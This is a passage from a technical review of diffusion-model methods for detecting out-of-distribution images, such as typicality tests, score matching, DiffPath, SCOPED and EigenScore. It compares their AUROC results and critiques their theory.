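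Low contrast is also a problem for methods that don't use reconstruction. AnomalyCLIP compares image features with text descriptions of normal and damaged objects. *Analyzing VLM-Based Approaches for Anomaly Classification and Segmentation* (2026) reports that AnomalyCLIP's AUROC was 0.939 for high-contrast defects, 0.900 for medium-contrast and 0.768 for low-contrast. If a diffusion model also misses faint defects, reconstruction may be only part of the cause.

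Researchers could separate the causes by running a diffusion model and a feature-based detector on the same faint defects and comparing their misses. *CXR-AD* (2025), a collection of X-ray images of electronic components, would be a suitable first dataset. In a sample of 62 images of one component, the local contrast of the defects ranged from 0.01 to 0.22 and averaged 0.109.

### Clouds and floodwater

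Some anomalies in satellite images are large and smooth. *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* (Le Bellier and Audebert, 2024) first tested clouds. With a model trained on cloud-free images, one-step pixel error had an AUROC of 0.851 when the OOD images were more than 10% cloud. Clouds are often smooth, but they are also bright, like the blank image in the Gaussian example. Average image brightness alone scored slightly higher, at 0.883.

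Floods were a harder test. Le Bellier and Audebert trained models on images of Germany and Louisiana taken before floods. In one test, all images taken after the flood were out-of-distribution. In the other, only images with flooded roads or buildings were out-of-distribution, and the in-distribution images included unflooded areas photographed after the flood.

They compared one-step restoration with their own method, ODEED, which adds no random noise. ODEED follows the model's deterministic path from the clean image to a chosen noise level, then follows it back and compares the result with the original.

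| Score | After the flood, Germany | After the flood, Louisiana | Flooded, Germany | Flooded, Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, MSE | 0.284 | 0.263 | 0.579 | 0.685 |
| One step, MSE | 0.288 | 0.422 | 0.685 | 0.734 |
| One step, LPIPS | 0.745 | 0.909 | 0.605 | 0.768 |
| ODEED, MSE | 0.656 | 0.690 | 0.836 | 0.869 |
| ODEED, LPIPS | 0.879 | 0.945 | 0.753 | 0.641 |

Images taken after the flood usually had a lower one-step pixel error than images taken before it. House numbers showed the same reversal, and LPIPS corrected it in both cases. But images of flooded roads and buildings had the higher pixel error, so visible flooding did not cause a reversal.

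These results are limited evidence about smooth water, because an image counted as flooded only if it contained a flooded road or building, and so probably contained sharp edges as well. An image of open water covering a field counted as not flooded. The smoothest floodwater was therefore treated as in-distribution, so a low error on it looked like a success. Le Bellier and Audebert mention this flaw in the labels but did not measure how smooth the images were. Comparing the compressed sizes of images from before and after the flood would show whether smoothness explains the reversal in the first test.

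The flooded test sets also appear to be small. Nearly all the published false-positive rates are multiples of 1/15 for Germany and 1/35 for Louisiana, which suggests that the sets had only 15 and 35 flooded images. With 15 images, an AUROC of 0.836 has a standard error of about 0.06. ODEED plausibly outperforms one-step pixel error, since it scored higher in both regions, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

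It is not obvious why ODEED works, because the deterministic path is reversible. Following it exactly in both directions would return any image unchanged, whether familiar or not, even with an imperfect denoiser, as long as the denoiser's output changes smoothly. The error comes from following the path in a small number of steps (20 in most of these tests), and should be largest where the path bends sharply.

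In the Gaussian model, the round trip multiplies each coefficient by a fixed factor, so an image without fine detail would again have a smaller error. Smooth anomalies would therefore have no advantage here. ODEED's better scores must come from something the model leaves out, or from flooded images having more detail than their surroundings.

Another test suggests that ODEED's pixel error depends very little on the training data. Le Bellier and Audebert treated each region's images as OOD for the model trained on the other region. The two AUROCs, 0.412 and 0.609, add up to 1.02. A sum of 1 would mean no dependence on the training data. The sum was 1.20 for one-step pixel error and 1.62 for one-step LPIPS. ODEED's pixel error even distinguished Louisiana images taken before the flood from those taken after it better with the German model (AUROC 0.808) than with Louisiana's own model (0.690).

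## Treating unusually low error as a warning: typicality tests and complexity corrections

Unusually low error can also be a sign of an anomaly. A model trained on CIFAR-10 usually reconstructs images of house numbers with lower pixel error than CIFAR-10 images, and a detector that flags only high errors can't use this difference. Researchers have tried flagging any score that is unusual for the training images, whether high or low. They have also tried estimating how low the score should be for an image this simple and subtracting that estimate. Most of these experiments date from before 2025, but later papers still use them as baselines.

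### The two-sided test

The earlier AUROC example had in-distribution errors of 10, 20, 30 and 40 and OOD errors of 4, 6, 8, 15 and 25, which gave an AUROC of 0.15. If each image is instead scored by how far its error is from the in-distribution average of 25, the in-distribution images score 15, 5, 5 and 15, and the OOD images score 21, 19, 17, 10 and 0. The OOD image has the higher score in 14 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC rises to 0.70.

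Reversing the original score gave 0.85. The two-sided test does worse because it also flags an in-distribution error of 40 as unusual. But it would catch an OOD image with an error of 100, which the reversed score would miss.

The size of this loss follows a simple rule. Suppose the in-distribution scores are symmetric around their centre and no OOD score lies above it. If the one-sided AUROC is $a$, the reversed score has an AUROC of $1-a$ and the two-sided score has

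$$1-2a,$$

because an in-distribution image can now outrank the OOD image from either side.

In the Gaussian model of images, the test can work very well. With 100 medium coefficients, the bright blank image had an error of 26.1 and a typical training image had 51.0. The errors of training images have a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the blank image lies about seven standard deviations below the average. With only one medium coefficient, the same image lies about half a standard deviation below, so the test would miss it.

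Real collections vary more than this model does. A photograph of an aeroplane in a clear sky belongs to CIFAR-10, but its error may be as low as a house number's. If a user accepts false alarms on 5% of training images and splits them evenly between the two tails, the test flags the 2.5% with the lowest errors, which will mostly be smooth. The test also becomes less sensitive to high errors than a one-tailed test with the same false alarm rate. If scores are Gaussian, the upper threshold moves from 1.64 to 1.96 standard deviations above the average. If OOD scores have the same spread but average two standard deviations higher, the detection rate falls from 64% to 52%.

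An OOD image with a score in the normal range goes undetected. Testing more images together can help if they all come from the same source, since averaging 100 scores makes the random spread ten times smaller. A shift of half a standard deviation, too small to detect in one image, then becomes a shift of five standard deviations. But a detector that has to judge each image as it arrives can't average scores this way.

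### Typicality with Glow

The typicality test that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 applies this idea to likelihoods. It works with any model whose likelihood can be computed or closely approximated. For a single image, Graham and colleagues used the score

$$\big|-\log p(x) - H\big|,$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images. They computed it with Glow. The third column of the table gives the AUROC that the rule above predicts from the plain likelihood. When the OOD scores lie above the centre instead of below it, the rule becomes $2a-1$.

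| Test | Likelihood | Predicted two-sided | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.061 | 0.878 | 0.886 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.888 |
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.085 | 0.830 | 0.811 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.523 | – | 0.403 |

The first four predictions are within 0.02 of the measured values, so in these cases the typicality test gains almost nothing beyond folding the likelihood around its centre. On SVHN against CIFAR-10, where the likelihood already ranked the images correctly, the test reduced performance by 0.019.

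The rule doesn't apply to CIFAR-10 against CelebA, because the faces' likelihoods fall on both sides of the centre. An AUROC of 0.403 means the faces' likelihoods tend to be closer to the CIFAR-10 average than those of CIFAR-10 images. If both sets of likelihoods were Gaussian with the same centre, this AUROC would require the faces' likelihoods to be about 73% as spread out as CIFAR-10's. This is plausible, since portraits vary less in complexity than a mixture of frogs, trucks and aeroplanes.

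Heng and colleagues quote a much higher figure for the same test on this pair, 0.848, from the paper that introduced density-of-states estimation. That paper also reports 0.995 for density-of-states estimation itself, compared with 0.546 in Graham and colleagues' rerun. Since both scores are higher in that paper, the most likely cause is a difference in how each group prepared the faces.

Resizing alone can have an effect this large. Heng and colleagues used a model that takes images of 64 by 64 pixels, so they enlarged CIFAR-10 images, which blurred them, and shrank CelebA images, which did not. Their detector then scored 0.999 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA. When they first shrank the CelebA images to 32 by 32 and then enlarged both sets, the score fell to 0.502, because the detector had been responding to blur.

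### Multi-scale score matching

Two opposite deviations can offset each other in a single total error. An image may lack fine detail, which lowers the total, and have an extreme brightness, which raises it. Measuring the error at several noise levels separates the two.

Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a detector on this principle. They used a forerunner of today's diffusion models that estimates the gradient of the log-density at each noise level. This gradient is confusingly called the score, and it points from an image towards more probable ones. It is closely related to the denoiser:

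$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(x) = \frac{D(x;\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}.$$

The gradient is therefore long when the denoiser would change the image a lot. Mahmood and colleagues computed its length at ten noise levels, from 1 down to 0.01 for pixel values between 0 and 1, and multiplied each length by $\sigma$ to make the levels comparable. This gives ten numbers per image:

$$\big[\sigma_1\lVert\nabla\log p_{\sigma_1}(x)\rVert,\ \dots,\ \sigma_{10}\lVert\nabla\log p_{\sigma_{10}}(x)\rVert\big].$$

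They then fitted a second, much simpler model to the lists from the training images. An image is suspicious if few training images have similar lists, so the test is two-sided at every noise level.

In the Gaussian model, the squared scaled length is $\sum_k(1-h_k)^2c_k^2/\sigma^2$, which is the image-dependent part of the reconstruction error divided by $\sigma^2$. In the three-coefficient example, the squared lengths at $\sigma=1$ and $\sigma=10$ are 0.27 and 0.26 for the typical image, 0.09 and 2.25 for the bright blank image, and 0.01 and 0.25 for the ordinary blank one. Both blank images are low at $\sigma=1$, but at $\sigma=10$ the bright one is very high and the ordinary one is normal. The squared lengths carry much the same information as reconstruction errors, but the detector uses them differently.

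Mahmood and colleagues used a one-dimensional example to explain why several noise levels are needed. Most of the data lie near 10, but there is a small isolated peak near 50. The gradient is close to zero at the top of both this peak and the main one. Only noise with a standard deviation of 20 was wide enough to connect the small peak with the main data and reveal it as an outlier, but that much noise made it hard to recognise outliers close to the main data.

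On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.955 when the second model was a Gaussian mixture, 0.967 with a normalizing flow and 0.991 with nearest neighbours. Later reruns gave similar AUROCs, 0.992 in Choi and colleagues and 0.957 in Heng and colleagues. The method needs ten network evaluations per image, while most of the reconstruction methods need hundreds or thousands.

In the DDPM-OOD experiments, Graham and colleagues tried outlier detectors only on pixel error and LPIPS together, so they didn't test whether pixel error alone would have been enough. A density fitted to the pixel errors would probably have corrected their reversal, since multi-scale score matching separates house numbers from CIFAR-10 without a perceptual distance. However, Graham and colleagues ran a multi-step sampler, which may matter. When Choi and colleagues replaced the one-step estimate with a consistency model's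 full restoration, the AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.707.

Some of the method's other results have not held up as well. Mahmood and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.999 or 1.000 on CIFAR-10 against shrunken photographs from LSUN and TinyImageNet. Choi and colleagues removed the noise that resizing had left in such images, along with categories that overlapped with CIFAR-10, and measured 0.587 on LSUN and 0.716 on ImageNet. The original scores probably depended on traces of resizing. The method scored 0.579 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

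A test on brain scans is more encouraging. Mahmood and colleagues trained on scans of children aged 9 to 11 and treated younger children as OOD. The AUROC was 0.999 for one-year-olds, 0.997 for two-year-olds, 0.961 for four-year-olds and 0.950 for six-year-olds. The younger children's scans came from a different research project, so differences between scanners may have helped the detector separate the groups. But the AUROC fell as the children's ages approached those of the training group, which suggests that the detector also responded to brain development.

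*Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024) extends the method to locate anomalies by fitting a density to the gradient lengths of patches instead of whole images. In principle, this detector could flag a lesion for being smoother than healthy tissue.

### DiffPath: the path from image to noise

Heng and colleagues' own detector, DiffPath, follows an image along the model's deterministic path to pure noise. It takes ten steps and records the estimated noise $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ at each one. The size of the estimate measures how fast the image is changing, and the difference between successive estimates indicates how sharply the path bends. The simplest version of DiffPath reduces the bending to one number,

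$$\sqrt{\sum_t \left\lVert \frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_{t+\Delta t},t+\Delta t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\Delta t}\right\rVert^2},$$

and fits a density to its values on the training images. It is therefore two-sided. Heng and colleagues justify this with a theorem that relates the distance between two distributions to the difference between their estimated noises. The theorem doesn't say which distribution has the larger estimates, so neither direction can be ruled out in advance. Nor does it guarantee that the sizes differ at all, because two estimates can have the same length and point in different directions.

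The one-number version did no better than chance at separating CIFAR-10 images from their photographic negatives, with an AUROC of exactly 0.500. Reversing the sign of every pixel roughly reverses the path, which leaves all lengths unchanged. Heng and colleagues therefore built a second version with six numbers: the sums of the first, second and third powers of the entries in the noise estimates, and the same three sums for their rates of change. Odd powers keep the sign, and the AUROC on negatives rose to 0.994.

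The diffusion model in DiffPath does not have to be trained on the in-distribution images. Only the density is fitted to them, so one diffusion model can serve many tasks. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the six-number version scored 0.910 with a model trained on faces, 0.939 with a model trained on CIFAR-10, and 0.338 with an untrained network. The one-number version scored higher on this pair, with 0.956 for the model trained on faces and 0.965 for a model trained on ImageNet, but its average over all pairs was lower.

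The results on CIFAR-10 against CelebA need more caution. DiffPath scored 0.897 with the model trained on faces, but 0.502 with the ImageNet model and 0.484 with the CIFAR-10 model. A user who doesn't know what the OOD images will look like can't count on having a model trained on similar images.

### SCOPED: gradient and curvature

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, use fewer evaluations. Their statistic compares the squared length of the gradient with the curvature of the log-density:

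$$T(x)=\frac{\lVert\nabla\log p(x)\rVert^2}{-\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2\log p(x)}.$$

Under standard conditions, the numerator and denominator have the same average over images drawn from $p$, so in high dimensions a typical image should have $T$ close to 1. For a Gaussian with $d$ independent coordinates of variance $v$, $T$ is $\lVert x\rVert^2/(dv)$, which is near 1 for almost every sample and 0 at the most probable point.

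For the three-coefficient images with noise of $\sigma=1$, averaging the numerator over the noise gives a ratio of 1.00 for the typical image, 0.88 for the bright blank one and 0.83 for the ordinary blank. The smooth images fall below 1, as they should. But a Gaussian has the same curvature everywhere, so in this model the ratio ranks images just as the gradient's length would. Any benefit from the curvature must come from the ways real images differ from a Gaussian.

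Computing the curvature exactly would take thousands of evaluations. Barkley and colleagues estimate it by nudging the input in a random direction and measuring how much the gradient changes along that direction, which takes about as much compute as one more evaluation. They do this at timesteps 1 and 300, fit a density to the in-distribution values at each, and keep the more anomalous of the two results. Using a density makes the test two-sided. The whole test takes about four evaluations, which can run in parallel.

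SCOPED scored 0.814 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, using the same model of faces as DiffPath. The table compares it with the other methods, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set in every row. The figures come from Heng and colleagues and from Barkley and colleagues.

| Score | Two-sided | Evaluations per image | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | No | 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.574 | 0.521 |
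| Multi-scale score matching | Yes | 10 | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.615 |
| DiffPath, six numbers | Yes | 10 | 0.910 | 0.897 | 0.590 |
| SCOPED | Yes | about 4 | 0.814 | 0.940 | 0.477 |

All three two-sided methods correct the reversal on house numbers, but none does much better than chance on CIFAR-100. This would make sense if the methods mainly detect unusual smoothness, since CIFAR-100 images are not unusually smooth.

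SCOPED is also sensitive to details that should hardly matter, in ways that the argument about typical images doesn't explain. With a single timestep, moving from $t=200$ to $t=300$ lowered the AUROC against SVHN from 0.964 to 0.774 and raised it against CelebA from 0.280 to 0.867. Barkley and colleagues rightly chose their timesteps without looking at OOD images, but this means a user can't tell which kind of anomaly a given choice will miss. They also multiply $T$ by the sign of the sum of the gradient's entries. Removing this factor raised the AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 0.468 to 0.863 in the matching comparison, but lowered the AUROC on CelebA against CIFAR-10 from 0.924 to 0.602.

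Some fast diffusion scores are one-sided. In *On Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2023), a network estimates how much noise would have turned a training example into the input, and only a high estimate counts as a warning. A simpler version without a network ranks inputs in the same order as their average distance to the nearest training examples, so it cannot flag an image for being too close to the training data.

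### Subtracting the compressed size

The second approach keeps a one-sided test but corrects the score. Serrà and colleagues, who had found that likelihood falls as compressed size rises, proposed subtracting one from the other:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - \ell(x),$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the number of bits in the losslessly compressed file. Since the first term is also a code length, the difference compares the trained model with a general-purpose compressor that has never seen the training set. The model should save the most bits on the kind of image it knows.

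In an invented example, an image of a frog takes 3.5 bits per value under the model and 5.5 in a compressed file, while an image of a house number takes 2.4 and 3.6. The model's code is shorter for the house number, so likelihood alone wrongly ranks it as the more normal image. But the model saves 2.0 bits per value over the compressed file on the frog and only 1.2 on the house number, which makes the house number more suspicious.

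The correction worked well for older models, raising the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN to 0.950 with Glow and 0.929 with PixelCNN++. For diffusion likelihood, Choi and colleagues list results from Liu and colleagues' tests, in which the correction raised the AUROC from 0.180 to 0.870 on the same pair and from 0.193 to 0.792 on CIFAR-100 against SVHN. It left the AUROC on SVHN against CIFAR-10 almost unchanged, at 0.973. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC only from 0.520 to 0.568, presumably because the two datasets differ little in complexity.

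Heng and colleagues' rerun got an even better result on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the correction raised the plain likelihood's AUROC from 0.091 to 0.921. But when they swapped the two datasets, the correction lowered it from 0.990 to 0.080. The table adds the AUROCs for the two directions, as before.

| Corrected diffusion likelihood | First against second | Second against first | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
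| CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Choi and colleagues | 0.870 | 0.973 | 1.843 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Heng and colleagues | 0.921 | 0.080 | 1.001 |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA, Heng and colleagues | 0.516 | 0.485 | 1.001 |
| CelebA and SVHN, Heng and colleagues | 0.972 | 0.028 | 1.000 |

In the rerun, the sum is 1 for every pair, so the score depended only on the images. It was apparently just compressed file size, with small files treated as suspicious. In Serrà and colleagues' data, PNG size used this way would score 0.923 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, almost the same as the rerun's 0.921. Perhaps the two terms were on different scales and file size outweighed the likelihood. Of the two results, only the 0.870 is evidence that the correction works for diffusion models, because the score behind it also ranked the images correctly in the other direction.

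### Low noise against all noise

A diffusion model can also supply its own correction. The complexity-corrected likelihood ratio from *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* relies on the fact that simplicity lowers the training loss most at low noise. Goodier and Campbell, who proposed it, take the average loss over timesteps up to a threshold $k$ and subtract the average over all $T$ timesteps:

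$$R(x)=\mathcal{L}^{<k}(x)-\mathcal{L}^{<T}(x).$$

A low value is suspicious because it means the image is easier to denoise at low noise than expected from its loss at high noise. The loss is the absolute error of the estimated noise, with weights that rise from 0.5 at the lowest timestep to 1.5 at the highest. The method needs no compressor or second model.

The table shows what the ratio does in the three-coefficient example. It uses unweighted squared error, treats $\sigma=1$ as low noise, and averages over $\sigma=1$ and $\sigma=10$ for the second term. The loss is the reconstruction error divided by $\sigma^2$. The "rough" image is a typical image with its medium coefficient tripled.

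| Image | Loss at $\sigma=1$ | Loss at $\sigma=10$ | Low minus all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Bright blank | 1.32 | 2.50 | −0.59 |
| Ordinary blank | 1.24 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Rough | 3.50 | 0.59 | 1.46 |

The ratio in effect replaces a test for extra detail with one for missing detail. Both blank images score as more suspicious than the typical one, including the ordinary blank, which had the lower error at every noise level. The rough image scores as the most normal of the four, although its loss is higher than the typical image's at both noise levels.

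Goodier and Campbell reported an AUROC of 0.964 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN with the threshold at half the timesteps, and between 0.947 and 0.960 with lower thresholds. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the ratio reached 1.000, up from 0.784 for the uncorrected loss. In both tests, the OOD images were the simpler ones. The example predicts trouble when the OOD images are more complex, and a run on SVHN against CIFAR-10 would test this.

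It is also unclear how much the ratio helped on house numbers, because the paper's 0.941 for the uncorrected loss is doubtful. If that figure is right, the ratio added only 0.023. If it is a reversed 0.059, the uncorrected loss failed almost completely and the ratio raised the score to 0.964.

### Intrinsic dimension as a second criterion

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) addresses why a model trained on photographs assigns high likelihood to simpler images but never generates them. Its explanation, like the typical-set argument, relies on volume. Simple images can vary in few directions, so the region around them has extremely little volume.

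Suppose the training images fill a ten-dimensional box with sides of length 1, where the model's density is about 1. A second box has two sides of length 1 and eight of length 0.01, so its volume is $10^{-16}$. If the model generates an image from the second box once in a million samples, the density there is $10^{-6}/10^{-16}$, or ten billion. Images in the second box therefore have about ten billion times the density of the training images, even though the model almost never generates them.

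An image's local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which it can vary while remaining plausible to the model. It is two in the thin box and ten in the other. The paper uses this dimension alongside likelihood, with a threshold for each. An image with high likelihood is still flagged if its intrinsic dimension is unusually low. The combination clearly outperformed likelihood alone.

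This test is more specific than typicality because it flags a high likelihood only when a low intrinsic dimension could explain it. It probably has the same drawback, though. A genuine training photograph of empty sky would also have a high likelihood and a low intrinsic dimension, so a threshold strict enough to catch house numbers might reject it.

The dimension is also difficult to measure. The estimator the paper used for diffusion models gives very different values from established estimators. The paper suggests that detection still worked because the estimates only have to put the images in the right order, not match their true dimensions.

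## Posterior covariance in place of error: EigenScore

The two-sided tests and complexity corrections keep a score that favours smooth images and change how the detector uses it. EigenScore, which Shoushtari and colleagues introduced in October 2025, replaces the score. It measures how much the clean images that could plausibly have produced the noisy one vary, rather than how much an image differs from its restoration. It treats wide variation as a sign that the image is OOD.

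### Reading the spread from the denoiser

The posterior covariance describes this spread. For the best denoiser, it follows from an identity that dates back to 1961:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x\mid x_\sigma)=\sigma^2\,\nabla D(x_\sigma).$$

Here $\nabla D$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes slightly. If a small change to the noisy image alters the restoration a lot, the noisy image could have come from quite different originals.

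The one-pixel image that is either black (−1) or white (+1) provides a check. Its best denoiser is $D(y)=\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$. At $\sigma=1$ and a noisy value of 0.5, the output is 0.46 and the slope is 0.79. White then has a probability of 73% and black 27%, so the variance is $1-0.46^2=0.79$, the same as the slope.

In a full-sized image, the trace of the covariance is the sum of the pixel variances, the part of the squared error that no denoiser can remove. Averaging it over noisy training images therefore gives the best denoiser's training error:

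$$\mathbb{E}_p\lVert x-D_p(x_\sigma)\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}_p\,\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(x\mid x_\sigma).$$

The subscript $p$ stands for the training distribution. In the three-coefficient Gaussian example at $\sigma=1$, the Jacobian's diagonal entries are the factors 0.990, 0.500 and 0.010. Their sum is 1.50, the error of the typical image.

The trace of the posterior covariance equals the error only on average over training images. In the Gaussian model, the covariance is the same for every input, so EigenScore would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. At $\sigma=10$, for example, the trace is 51 for the bright blank image, although its actual error is 250. With a real denoiser, any signal has to come from changes in the Jacobian from one image to the next.

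The one-pixel image shows how such a signal can arise. At $\sigma=0.5$, the posterior variance averages 0.07 for black and white pixels and 0.36 for a grey one, which never occurs in training. The grey pixel lies halfway between the two familiar values, so the noise often leaves both plausible. (Pixel error would also catch it, since the average squared error rises from 0.07 to 0.64.)

### Finding the largest eigenvalues

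An eigenvalue of the covariance is the variance of the candidate images along one direction, such as "brighter sky". The Jacobian of a 32 by 32 colour image has more than nine million entries, so EigenScore never computes it in full. It uses a procedure by Manor and Michaeli to find the few largest eigenvalues:

1. pick a random direction $v$ for each eigenvalue wanted;
2. denoise the noisy image twice, once shifted by $+cv$ and once by $-cv$ for a small $c$, and divide the difference between the outputs by $2c$, which gives approximately $\nabla D\,v$;
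3. make the resulting directions perpendicular to each other and rescale them to length 1;
4. repeat from step 2 a few times, then multiply the length of each last result, before rescaling, by $\sigma^2$.

Multiplying $v$ by the Jacobian scales its component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so repetition turns $v$ towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. In the Gaussian example, if $v$ starts with equal coarse and medium parts, each round multiplies the coarse part by 0.99 and the medium part by 0.5. After five rounds, the medium part is about 3% as large as the coarse one.

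The standard settings use three eigenvalues, five timesteps from 100 to 300 and 20 random noise draws, which comes to 600 network evaluations per round for each image. Using five draws instead lowered the average AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.832. The detector adds up the eigenvalues at each timestep, converts the sums to Z-scores using the training images, and flags an image as suspicious only if its Z-scores add up to a high total.

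Barkley and colleagues use the same Jacobian in SCOPED. For an image with $n$ values, the curvature in their statistic equals $(n-\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla D)/\sigma^2$. SCOPED therefore depends on the sum of all the Jacobian's eigenvalues, while EigenScore uses only the largest few.

### Two different inequalities

Shoushtari and colleagues argue that OOD images must show a wider spread. They begin with a correct result, which expresses the divergence between two distributions as the extra error from using the wrong denoiser, added up over noise levels. Write $E_q(D_p)$, as before, for the average error of the training-set denoiser on images from an OOD distribution $q$. The result rests on the fact that

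$$E_q(D_p)\ \ge\ E_q(D_q),$$

because no denoiser can do better on $q$ than the one built for it. But a detector has only $D_p$, and it compares different images under that one model. It needs

$$E_q(D_p)\ >\ E_p(D_p).$$

The paper treats the second inequality as if it followed from the first, and says that the error on OOD images is guaranteed to be larger on average. Smooth images are a counterexample. In the hand calculation, the model trained on detailed images had a higher error on smoother images than a denoiser built for them, but a lower error than it had on detailed images.

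An illustration in the paper has the same problem. A model trained on faces and a model trained on CIFAR-100 both restore the same noisy faces, and the CIFAR-100 model produces blurrier restorations and larger leading eigenvalues. This supports the first inequality, which compares two models on the same images, but a detector compares two kinds of image under the same model.

The further step from larger error to larger covariance relies on the equality between error and trace, which holds only for training images. This gap can work in EigenScore's favour, because a house number may have a low error and still have a large covariance. The method may therefore work even though the theory does not settle which way the ranking goes, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

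### Why keep only the leading eigenvalues?

Shoushtari and colleagues give two reasons for dropping the smaller eigenvalues. One is a lemma that, under heavy noise, all eigenvalues approach $\sigma^2$, so the many small ones mostly reflect the noise. The other is a standard theorem that the eigenvectors with the $K$ largest eigenvalues capture the most variance of any $K$ perpendicular directions.

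The lemma is wrong. A Gaussian coefficient with variance $L$ has the eigenvalue $L\sigma^2/(L+\sigma^2)$, which approaches $L$ as the noise grows and $\sigma^2$ as the noise vanishes. At $\sigma=10$, the eigenvalues in the three-coefficient example are 50, 0.99 and 0.01, rather than a common value of 100. The proof shows that $\sigma^2\nabla^2\log p$ stays bounded, then treats it as if it went to zero.

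Its practical conclusion is still partly right, but for a different reason. Overwhelming noise hides the input, so the covariance becomes the same for every image, and very high noise levels should add little. The theorem about variance is correct, but the directions in which plausible images vary most may not be the ones that separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. According to the paper, theory does not determine $K$.

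There may be a better reason to use only the largest eigenvalue, at least for smooth images. When a denoiser averages a flat patch of 64 pixels, its Jacobian has one eigenvalue of 1 and 63 of zero. On a textured patch, it might preserve 20 patterns almost completely, giving about 20 eigenvalues near 1. The full trace would make the denoiser look far more certain about the flat patch, just as the reconstruction error does. The largest eigenvalue is about the same for both patches, so using it alone removes most of that difference.

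This explanation is an inference, but the paper's ablation is consistent with it. The table shows the results with fixed settings, along with a pixel-error baseline at the same timesteps. The average covers 12 dataset pairs.

| Score | CelebA against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against SVHN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.945 | 0.803 | 0.713 | 0.840 |
| Two largest | 0.919 | 0.793 | 0.679 | 0.838 |
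| Three largest | 0.893 | 0.778 | 0.648 | 0.834 |
| Pixel error | 0.220 | 0.184 | 0.147 | 0.652 |

Each additional eigenvalue made house numbers harder to detect. The pixel error, which on training data matches the sum of all the eigenvalues, reversed the ranking on all three pairs. This result, from the paper's own models, contradicts the claim that OOD images must have the larger error.

With three eigenvalues, EigenScore gets about four-fifths of its total improvement over pixel error from these three pairs. On the other nine, the averages are much closer, at 0.854 for EigenScore and 0.808 for pixel error. An AUROC for the full trace would help test the explanation, but it is missing. If the explanation is right, the trace should do much worse on SVHN than the largest eigenvalue.

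The argument predicts roughly equal scores for smooth and textured images, so it does not explain why images of house numbers score higher. Perhaps, like the grey pixel, they lie between several familiar kinds of image.

### Results against other detectors

Shoushtari and colleagues trained new diffusion models and ran older detectors on them for comparison. Their main results average 0.869 for EigenScore and 0.817 for DDPM-OOD, the next best. (The 12 individual EigenScore figures actually average 0.867.)

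| Method | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CelebA against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 0.944 | 0.992 | 0.870 | 0.618 | 0.817 |
| LMD | 0.821 | 0.950 | 0.748 | 0.601 | 0.771 |
| DiffPath | 0.729 | 0.964 | 0.724 | 0.554 | 0.784 |
| EigenScore | 0.825 | 0.896 | 0.683 | 0.884 | 0.869 |

EigenScore's overall lead over DDPM-OOD comes from the nine pairs in which SVHN is not the OOD set, where it averages 0.889 and DDPM-OOD averages 0.778. On the three pairs in which SVHN's smooth images are the OOD set, EigenScore averages 0.801, below DDPM-OOD's 0.935.

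EigenScore's most impressive result is 0.884 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, because the two datasets hardly differ in smoothness and pixel error scored only 0.629. With the datasets swapped, however, EigenScore drops to 0.652. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* suggests that a dataset with 100 classes raises the posterior covariance for ordinary images too, so OOD images stand out less. This would mean that $E_p(D_p)$, which the proof leaves out, is large.

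EigenScore also scored 0.973 on CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. This score may partly reflect resizing, since TinyImageNet images have to be shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and CIFAR images do not. DiffPath, which responds strongly to resizing, scored 0.993 on the same test but only 0.554 against CIFAR-100.

### Choosing the noise levels

The averages are not directly comparable, because Shoushtari and colleagues tuned EigenScore separately for each pair. They drew a validation set of 500 in-distribution and 500 OOD images and, according to their project page, used it to choose the timesteps and the way of combining noise draws. They used only timestep 150 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but timesteps 450 and 500 for CIFAR-100 against CelebA. A user who does not know what the OOD images will look like can't make these choices, so the main results do not qualify as unsupervised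 detection.

When every pair uses the same settings, the average falls from 0.869 to 0.834, still slightly above DDPM-OOD's 0.817. The result for CIFAR-10 against SVHN falls from 0.825 to 0.778, and for CIFAR-100 against CelebA from 0.700 to 0.448.

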